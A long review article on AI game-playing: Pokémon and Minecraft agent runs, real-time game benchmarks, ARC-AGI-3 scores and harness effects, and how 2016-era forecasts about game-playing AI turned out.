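| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, May 2025 | Labelled map, specialised copies of Gemini, detailed advice | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Text labels for items and characters | Stuck in Victory Road |
| Gemini, Blue, around March 2026 | No minimap or specialised copies, but could write its own route-finding code | Finished |
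| Claude Opus 4.7, Red, May 2026 | Walkable tiles marked, a zoom tool, stored screenshots; no critic | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, June 2026 | No maps, navigation aids or game-state text | Finished |

Results improved even as the models got less help, which is good evidence that the models themselves got better. The Claude harness also gained tools, which may explain some of the improvement. But the zoom tool, which seemed designed for the Victory Road switches, was unnecessary for seeing them.

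It is harder to say how much of this is learning to play, because these models were trained on text about Pokémon. Anthropic published no step count, cost or number of attempts for FireRed, so qingze tried to reproduce the start of the game. Playing a Chinese fan translation, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Although it was instructed to ignore anything it remembered about Pokémon, it wrote down an errand, including the city to visit and the item to collect, 141 turns before the game gave it that item. Remembering a walkthrough removes much of the exploration that a new game would require, though the model must still move the character and solve any puzzle whose layout it can't recall.

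### Four agents and a dragon

Minecraft is at least as well documented as Pokémon, and its ending is much harder to reach. The player must gather materials in two dimensions, find a hidden portal to a third, and kill the Ender Dragon there. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents did this in 27 hours and 14 minutes, starting from a random world, without being given a plan or assigned roles.

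The agents played without seeing the screen. Each one wrote a short program, such as one to walk somewhere and mine all the nearby iron, and an existing library called Mineflayer carried it out. The agent then read a text report of what had happened and wrote the next program. Together, the agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and died 605 times.

Some of the programs were clever. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the stronghold that contains the portal, so one agent threw two from different places, recorded their paths, and calculated where the lines crossed. The result was 43 metres from the portal room. The dragon took longer, and the agents spent nearly 14 hours in its dimension. For much of that time, they failed to deal with the crystals that kept restoring its health. About 21 hours into the run, one agent worked out that the crystals were healing the dragon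 and that the agents could reach them by climbing stacks of dirt.

With Mineflayer, the agents avoided most of what makes Minecraft hard for a program like Dreamer 4, which plays from the screen. They received the exact position of every block and creature around them, including blocks hidden behind rock, and a pathfinding plugin planned their routes. They could also read the dragon's internal state. The game was set to Easy difficulty, and there was only one run. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and say that the run tests whether a model can turn its knowledge of Minecraft into working programs and teamwork, not whether it can play an unfamiliar game.

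They call it the first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents without human-written game-specific tools beyond the standard library. That qualification matters because they also cite a Claude Opus 5 agent that had killed the dragon in September 2026 on Normal difficulty, using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. It is more striking that the agents pursued one goal for more than a day, sharing notes and recovering each other's belongings, for about $520 at introductory prices.

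### When the game doesn't wait

Pokémon mostly pauses until the player acts, and a Minecraft program can run for half a minute without the model. Many games neither pause nor let a program run that long without new decisions from the model. A language model may think for several seconds before each move, and by then the situation has changed. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model saw the board. But the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it turned one square too late and died.

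In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on six types of game, first with the game paused during each decision and then with it running. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to respond. It beat Jev, a small, fast decision model, in five of the six types when the games paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

Luo and colleagues describe a similar test on four public benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 when it had time to think, but only 17.6 when the games kept running. A policy with 8 billion parameters, trained on gameplay for the Gamer project, fell only from 33.9 to 29.5, which put it well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol when the games kept running.

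The gap is larger still in *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), because its 100 small games were designed to require quick reactions. In one, the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused. Since the tasks were otherwise the same, Astra's slowness accounts for most of its failures at normal speed. When allowed to write code, Astra wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its pass rate at normal speed rose to 31%.

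*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a harness around this trick. At each decision, the model can press one key, send a fixed sequence of keys, or write a small program that reads the screen and plays on its own for up to two minutes. Control returns to the model when the program finishes, requests help or encounters an unexpected screen. For a space shooter, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a program that located its ship by the hull's blue pixels and steered away from nearby bright red pixels while firing.

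| Test | Player | Game paused | Game running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks, average score | GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| | Gamer's 8-billion-parameter policy | 33.9 | 29.5 |
| Gym-Anything-RT, pass rate | GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 9% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, allowed to write code | – | 31% |
| GameWorld, success rate | GPT-6.1 Sol, one action per decision | 84.1% | 42.9% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol with AutoPILOT | 82.9% | 80.0% |

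The GameWorld rows use the same model, so harnesses that allowed only one action per decision caused much of what looks like a limit of language models. Time pressure isn't always the main problem, though. In *LiveCraft* (2026), which tests models in Minecraft from the screen, pausing the world raised Claude Opus 5.5's score only from 30.3 to 38.4. *OmniGameArena* (2026) found that counting models' thinking time against them hurt GPT-5.5 in single-player games but slightly helped two other models. Specialists keep an advantage where precise control matters. In *AtariBench* (2026), policies trained separately on each game beat all nine general models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in 14 of 16 games.

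### The argument that language models can't play new games

Julian Togelius, who had called SIMA 2 an interesting result, is sceptical about general game playing. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper in which Togelius and colleagues argue that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games. The models learn from huge amounts of text, but not from sequences of game states and actions, and they have no good way to build up knowledge over many hours of play. When they seem to succeed at a well-known game, they often rely heavily on elaborate software made for that game.

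Togelius and colleagues propose a demanding test in which an AI must learn a game it has never seen in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, and without massive simulation. They think passing it would probably require new architectures.

Later results in 2026 weaken the point about special software. Fable 5 finished FireRed with very little special software. AutoPILOT used the same general instructions for 120 browser games, changing only the descriptions of the game, task and controls. In those tests, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts while the games kept running, with no training specific to those games.

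Togelius and colleagues explain AI's success at programming by comparing coding to a game that has clear rules and quick feedback and that models have practised extensively. But a model that codes well can also write a program to play another game, as AutoPILOT and the Minecraft agents did. Skill at coding, the one "game" they concede to language models, therefore carries over to other games, at least those a short program can play well.

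There is also some evidence that models learn during play. In the browser games where standing still is dangerous, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of the time without restarts and 54.2% when it could restart up to 20 times. A harness limited to one action per decision improved from 8.3% to 15.8%. Some of AutoPILOT's gain must come from having more chances, since its programs use few of the model's limited decisions, but the model could also revise its program after each loss.

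None of these results meets the test that Togelius and colleagues set. Each AutoPILOT trial allowed at most 33 minutes of game time, and many of the games were familiar kinds of shooters, platformers and puzzles. The runs that lasted for days were in Pokémon and Minecraft, which the models' training data covered at length. In Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game with probably less written advice to memorise, Cotra judged in August that agents were still well below a top human player with 50 hours of practice. These results therefore don't refute the claim by Togelius and colleagues about learning a long, unfamiliar game. But the case for needing a new architecture looks weaker than it did, because changing the harness alone nearly doubled the same model's success rate.

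## Unfamiliar games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

A model that finishes Pokémon may have worked the game out, relied on a remembered walkthrough, or both. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded in 2024, wanted a test that models couldn't pass from memory. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 original games, and players aren't told the rules or the goal. Every leading model ARC Prize tested scored below 1% when it released the benchmark in March 2026, but one model scored 100% that November.

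### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on squares or undo a move, and has to find out what these actions do. Nothing changes until the player acts, so a model loses nothing by thinking slowly. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

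*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games. One is a maze in which the player has to disarm turrets on the way to a goal. In the other, the player can rewind. This creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan a route on which the ghost will hold a switch open.

The launch prompt contained the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for replying. Models had to discover what counted as winning. DeepMind's AdA also faced hidden rules, but it was given its goal and had trained on an enormous number of similar tasks.

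The designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

A preview had revealed another weakness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that near-random search could make progress in some games, and that the winning agent took about 256,000 actions and scored 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen. For the full release, the designers checked that a million random moves would not solve any level after the first.

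Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, for its official scores and reserves the last 55 for a prize competition. It requires AI companies to agree not to keep any data from the semi-private games, but accepts that some could leak over time.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that most people could. The play counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only two of 14 finished another.

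### Scoring a level

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the agent's number of actions, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline at the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. Suppose five people completed a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions, making the baseline 20. An agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. An agent that takes 16 would score 156%, but the cap reduces this to 115%.

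At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's action count, 15 in this example, and level scores were capped at 100%. The agent that took 25 actions would have scored only 36% under those rules. ARC Prize changed both rules in April, partly because one player's lucky early choice could set the baseline for a level. The old cap also meant that a player couldn't make up for a weak level with strong ones. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* had finished a game in 469 actions, against a baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6%.

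A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first level gets at most 1/21, or 4.8%.

An average person would score well below 100%, because each level's baseline excludes people who fail it. OpenAI estimated from the published human games that the average tester scored 48%.

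### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows official scores on the semi-private games. The March score uses the revised rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% under the original rules. The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

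| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Other companies caught up with Astra within weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% in November.

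Many smaller models scored low on ARC-AGI-3. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55%. It had reached 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which a model sees a few worked examples of a grid puzzle and has to infer the rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can be good at inferring a rule from examples chosen for it and still be poor at exploring an unfamiliar game. Some of the gap could come from the harness, since the list gives one score per model and omits the harness used.

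### What the two harnesses remember

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded all of GPT-5.6's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

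OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and replacing long histories with a summary, a technique called *compaction*. On the public games, GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

ARC Prize now also tests models with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses whatever memory features the model's developer offers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

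| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the provider's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Forgetting must therefore have caused most of its failures with the standard harness. At high effort, the full test also cost less with the provider's harness, about $18,800 compared with $40,700.

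People disagree about which score should count. At launch, ARC Prize excluded special harnesses from official scores because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. Neither game was among the three used to build the harnesses, so the example shows that transfer was uneven, although ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

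The objection hardly applies to the provider's harness, which contains no advice about games and uses the same memory features that OpenAI's customers get for other work. This harness also seems closer to the conditions for human testers, who can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, which has the advantage of being the same for every company. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings creates a "potential parity issue" but is acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

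### Rules written down and tested

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recorded games to examine where the spring models failed. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it should combine the two to copy the pattern in the corner of the screen. GPT-5.5 misidentified a symbol-matching game as Breakout.

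Winning a level could reinforce a model's misunderstanding of a game. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

Astra's notes from September look very different. In a game with several extending mechanisms, which Astra numbered by colour, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other notes recorded each mechanism's length and the coordinates of the buttons that controlled it. Astra had invented this shorthand during play. Together, the notes form a small symbolic world model, a written account of what is on the board and what each action will do. MuZero also planned with a world model, but it learned that model in its network's weights through long training, whereas Astra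 wrote its own within a few hundred moves and could correct it at any time.

Notes like these don't show whether the model checked its rules. Clearer evidence comes from PRO-LONG, a harness that saves every action and board to a file and lets the model write code. Fox and colleagues describe how Claude Fable 5 wrote a Python simulator of the same game and replayed its earlier actions through it. The model compared the predicted boards with the real ones and revised one of its rules. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG on the turret maze, the model wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

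*Schema* (2026) builds a harness around this procedure and adds a search through the predicted boards for a winning sequence of actions. But developers don't have to tell a model to work this way. WorldModeler, a rival harness, has about 600 lines of instructions on building a simulator, while PRO-LONG's prompt has about 30 lines. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, WorldModeler scored 45.1% on the public games, and PRO-LONG scored 41.2% with less than a fifth of the tokens. Access to the complete record mattered more than the length of the instructions, raising scores by an average of 18 percentage points over the same coding agents without it.

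### Fewer actions than people

With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. It therefore needed less experience with a new game than a typical successful human player did.

The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because it counts only actions and Astra could reason at length before each one. The human testers had more reason to hurry than to save moves, because ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, on top of a fixed fee. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

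### What people expected

ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI on action efficiency. In its 2025 preview, it said that this measure showed a clear divide between humans and AI, and before the full launch it still thought that an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. Brute-force methods did, but the best language models generally played a game about as efficiently as people once they understood it.

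Chollet's estimate of when frontier models would saturate the test was fairly good. Commenters in a forum thread that intenex started quote him as saying in February that it would take "about one year", or less if companies targeted the test directly. After Astra, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were more doubtful. In late spring, they gave a 16% chance that any model would reach the human baseline in 2026, and one trader put it below 1%. In mid-June, traders in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 52% chance that it would happen before January 2027. Less than three months later, Astra passed 50%.

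Official scores had barely moved by then, but results with harnesses gave an earlier warning. In April, a trader on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* linked to a simple harness and 
said Opus 4.6 had apparently scored about 80% on the public games with it. That number is doubtful, because the link led to a blog by Alexis Fox, whose team later reported 42.4% for the same model and called it the best public result. The later test stopped each game after 500 actions, which might explain some of the difference.

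Even 42.4% is far above an official score of 0.50%. The two scores come from different sets of games, and ARC Prize has described the public set as easier at one time and harder at another, but a difference in difficulty can't plausibly explain so large a gap. A forecaster who looked only at the official leaderboard would have badly underestimated what the spring models could do with a good memory and the ability to run code.

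That spring, the commenter momom2 came close to identifying the missing step, arguing in *momom2's shortform* that the test would become "pretty trivial" once developers trained models to build their own harness at the start of a task. The memory features that OpenAI already offered its customers turned out to be enough for Astra.

### How far the skill extends

Companies may have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder noted that targeted training could plausibly explain Opus 5's gain, since Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, though there was no evidence that it had seen the test games. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour codes for those puzzles without being told them.

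If the same is true here, Astra's result would resemble AdA's in showing fast adaptation inside a familiar kind of world. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 came out before the full set of games and still did fairly well with PRO-LONG. The hidden games also use many mechanics that the public ones don't.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and found Astra's use of them "extraordinarily vindicating". He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and said that success on ARC-AGI-3 did not prove AGI. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and complained that little was known about how it worked.

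ARC Prize largely agrees about the limits. It calls Astra a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but doesn't claim it is AGI. Unlike most real problems, ARC-AGI-3's games are small and deterministic, and each has a fixed goal that the player can eventually discover.

Fox and colleagues also tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, which gives some evidence of how much these conditions matter. NetHack is a dungeon game with a random layout, in which a successful run can take tens of thousands of actions and death ends the run. Their best attempt scored 40.8%, meaning that a person who got that far would have an estimated 40.8% chance of winning. It came from a series of five attempts at the same dungeon, with a record of earlier attempts available. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Fable 5 scored 97.4% with PRO-LONG, counting the better of two runs. Models already know a lot about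 NetHack's rules, so the difficulty there must come mostly from the game's length and the risk of a fatal mistake.

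## How forecasts about game-playing AI turned out

Chollet's estimate for ARC-AGI-3 covered a single test and took less than a year to check. The best record of long-run forecasts comes from 2016, when machine-learning researchers gave dates and probabilities for several game-playing tasks. More than ten years later, the dates in many of those forecasts have passed.

### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered in May and June 2016. Respondents estimated when each of 32 tasks would become *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can be feasible before anyone has done it, which makes the forecasts difficult to score.

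Each researcher saw only a few of the tasks, so each forecast comes from far fewer than 352 people. Grace counted 39 answers for the main Atari task, split between two versions of the question. In one version, people estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the other, they gave the chance after a set number of years. Both groups gave the Atari task a 50% chance after ten years, but the first group's median answer was 90% after 15 years, while the second group's was only 60% after 20.

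Levermore (2023) lists the median answers to the first version. The table gives them as calendar years, counting from mid-2016. It also includes the 50% dates from a 2022 repeat of the survey, taken from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% date in 2022 survey | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 2027 | Probably feasible by 2020 |
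| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | 2027 | No known demonstration; EfficientZero used two hours |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 | No known demonstration; AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | No known demonstration |
| Beat the best Go players after about 50,000 practice games | 2019 | 2024 | 2035 | 2032 | No known demonstration; AlphaGo Zero used 4.9 million |
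| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 2032 | Unclear |

The poker forecast was almost exactly right. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at Texas hold 'em.

Two of the ten-year median forecasts came due in 2026. The first was for all Atari games, which a laboratory could probably have managed years earlier. The second, for a random computer game, is harder to judge. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in few moves, but those games pause until the player moves. Astra did badly at fast games that keep running between its moves. A large laboratory might well be able to fix this within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires. Still, nobody seems to have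 compared a model with novices on randomly chosen games, so it is too early to call the forecast right or wrong.

The researchers were too optimistic about several of the other tasks. They gave poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft and 20-minute Atari a 90% chance of being achieved by dates that have now passed. If 90% had been about right, three or four of these should have been achieved, but only poker has a clear public demonstration. This may be partly because laboratories lost interest. AlphaStar was already close to the top at StarCraft in 2019, and building a champion Angry Birds player brings little money or prestige. A missing demonstration is therefore fairly weak evidence that a task is still infeasible.

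### How good is a Brier score of 0.21?

Levermore scored all 32 tasks in early 2023 and gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that somebody gave to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to do the work, Levermore compared the tasks achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. When that date fell between two dates for which the researchers had given probabilities, Levermore used the lower probability. The researchers had given StarCraft 50% after five years and 90% after ten, so the forecast counted as 50%. Nobody had achieved the task, so the squared error was (0.5 − 0)², or 0.25. The poker forecast counted as 90% and someone had achieved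 the task, so its squared error was 0.01.

Levermore counted ten tasks that AI had achieved, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away, at about 0.27, or 1.5 times closer, at 0.29. Levermore concluded that they had forecast fairly well, though AI had progressed faster than they expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

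That verdict is a little generous. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, without knowing which tasks were easier. But nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right figure, and Levermore's rounding probably made the researchers look less accurate than they were. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. However, this was a single shuffle, and the average over many would be about 0.27.

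### Did Agent57 meet the Atari forecast?

The researchers had forecast when AI would "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". Agent57 covered only the 57 benchmark games, but Grace judged that this was probably enough. She thought most respondents had taken "all Atari games" to mean that benchmark, or at most the games for the Atari 2600 console, which she expected a large laboratory could manage.

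Levermore, who counted only what laboratories had publicly achieved, marked the same task as unmet, probably because nobody had shown an agent that played every Atari game. Alexander also marked it as unmet, but described the task as beating "the best human Atari players", a far higher standard than beating a professional tester.

Grace's reading fits the original question better, since the researchers were forecasting what a laboratory *could* do. Accepting it makes the researchers' forecasts look less accurate. They had given the task a 10% chance by the date Levermore used, so marking it as met raises the task's score from 0.01 to 0.81. The average score rises from 0.21 to 0.24 for all 32 tasks, and from 0.11 to 0.23 for the seven game tasks in the table.

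The game forecasts look even worse as of December 2026. If the Atari task counts as met, Levermore's method gives the forecasts for the seven tasks a score of 0.34 with the random-game task unmet and 0.46 with it met. Both scores are worse than the score for answering 50% every time. The calculation may be too harsh because it treats every task without a known demonstration as unmet, and seven tasks are too few to say much about the researchers' skill.

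### Asking again in 2019, 2022 and 2023

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey, carried out mostly in September and October 2019. It replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", which is easier to check. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that the Atari task would be achieved by 2024. DeepMind announced Agent57 five to six months after the survey. The best agents of 2019 were only a few games short, so most respondents had probably not followed Atari results closely.

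Zhang and colleagues agree with Grace that Agent57 met the forecast. They also combined the 2016 answers differently, fitting a curve to each person's answers and taking the median of the curves' parameters. This moved the 50% date for Atari from 2026 to late 2033, and the date for poker from 2019 to mid-2021. The Atari forecast was therefore about six years too late or more than 13, depending on how the answers are combined. The low probabilities from people who answered the second version of the question may account for much of the gap.

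The 2022 survey was more obviously wrong. It included poker again to keep the questions the same, and the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the poker milestone by 2027, although it had done so in 2019. Alexander considered whether they had assumed there must be a catch. But they did no better on tasks that ChatGPT first achieved three months later, which their median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

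Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a task of that difficulty. If so, the same answer can look right in one survey and wrong in the next. Over the six years between the surveys, the 50% date moved later by a median of three years across all the tasks. For the seven game tasks the median was six years, so researchers in 2022 typically thought these tasks were as many years away as researchers had thought in 2016.

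The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers, with about 250 answering for each task. It again kept the old tasks, including any that AI had already achieved. On average, the 50% dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier than in 2022, though 11 tasks moved later. Respondents still gave AI at least an even chance of managing the 20-minute Atari task within ten years. The larger sample greatly reduces the effect of random variation, but it can't correct for respondents who haven't noticed what AI can already do.

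### Brundage's trend lines

Miles Brundage followed Atari scores much more closely. In April 2016 he plotted the mean and median human-normalised scores of the best agents and extended each trend both as a straight line and as an exponential curve. In May he predicted that the best median would be around 190–250% by the end of the year. In January 2017 he wrote that two new DeepMind papers had reported results near the bottom and top of that range.

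He then made new forecasts with stated probabilities. These four concern games or transfer:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% at the end of 2017 | 80% | Correct: DeepMind's Ape-X reached 434% |
| Over 120% of the tester's score in Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017 | 70% | Wrong: about ten months too early |
| A "really impressive" result in transfer learning in 2017 | 70% | Debatable |
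| An AI beats a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018 | 50% | Correct: AlphaStar won private matches that December |

The median was a good measure to extrapolate because it combines dozens of games, so many small improvements can raise it. Montezuma's Revenge was a single game, and progress on it depended on better exploration, which was a stubborn problem. Brundage knew that agents were already scoring close to 75% of the tester's level, and he thought his forecast would seem less provocative to people who followed the field. But an agent that reaches the easier rooms doesn't necessarily keep improving at the same rate. In October 2018, OpenAI reported that an agent had beaten average human performance on the game without using demonstrations.

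Other forecasters expected a longer wait. Anthony's (2017) Metaculus question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?*, drew predictions from 90 people. The last estimate before the question closed in August 2018 was June 2019.

The transfer forecast is hard to score because most of its criteria measure attention. Brundage would have accepted a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a keynote talk at a major conference, widespread coverage in the technology press, or the agreement of seven out of ten experts. A famous paper could therefore have qualified even if it described only modest transfer. He mentioned OpenAI's Universe as a possible source of the result, but it produced no such result. The four forecasts have a Brier score of 0.32 if this one counts as wrong and 0.22 if it counts as right.

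### "Weakly general AI" and Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge also became part of one of the best-known forecasting questions about general AI. In January 2020 Metaculus users began predicting when a "weakly general" system would be publicly announced. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the resolution criteria. A single system must be able to:

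- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for conversational programs;
- score at least 90% on a robust test of interpreting ambiguous sentences, such as Winogrande;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, using the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

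The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game. This requirement rules out a chatbot joined to a separate Atari agent.

The game requirement looks odd now, because AI had beaten the tester at Montezuma's Revenge before the question opened. But the time limit of a hundred hours of play makes it much harder. That is about 22 million frames, and Agent57 trained on billions. Agent57 also couldn't answer SAT questions. Language models became good at the written tests, but few people had much reason to check whether they could explore a 1980s video game.

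The median forecast changed a great deal. Figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and later ones from Metaculus itself.

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| Around early 2022 | October 2042 |
| Around spring 2023 | January 2026 |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 |
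| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 |

Alexander also describes an earlier swing, in which the median fell to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and then rose again. The next big fall came around April 2022. Most commenters on the question credited PaLM, a large Google language model from that month, which suggested that larger models would keep getting better. Gato, which could both chat and play Atari, may also have contributed, but it appeared in May, too soon after PaLM to tell from the median how much it mattered.

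By spring 2023 the forecast had become too optimistic, at least about when the question would resolve, since January 2026 passed without a resolution. A trader on a related market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, had anticipated this and bet against it at 29%, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the need for a unified system.

In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said that models had met every criterion except the Atari game. They may not have met the third, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and a strict judge could reject it for that.

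Metaculus still listed the question as open in the second half of 2026, with 1,800 forecasters and a median of 3 September 2027. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. That range is wide given that most of the tasks look easy for current models, but forecasters also have to predict when someone will demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, or when its developers will credibly say that it can. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts the author selects decide by majority vote.

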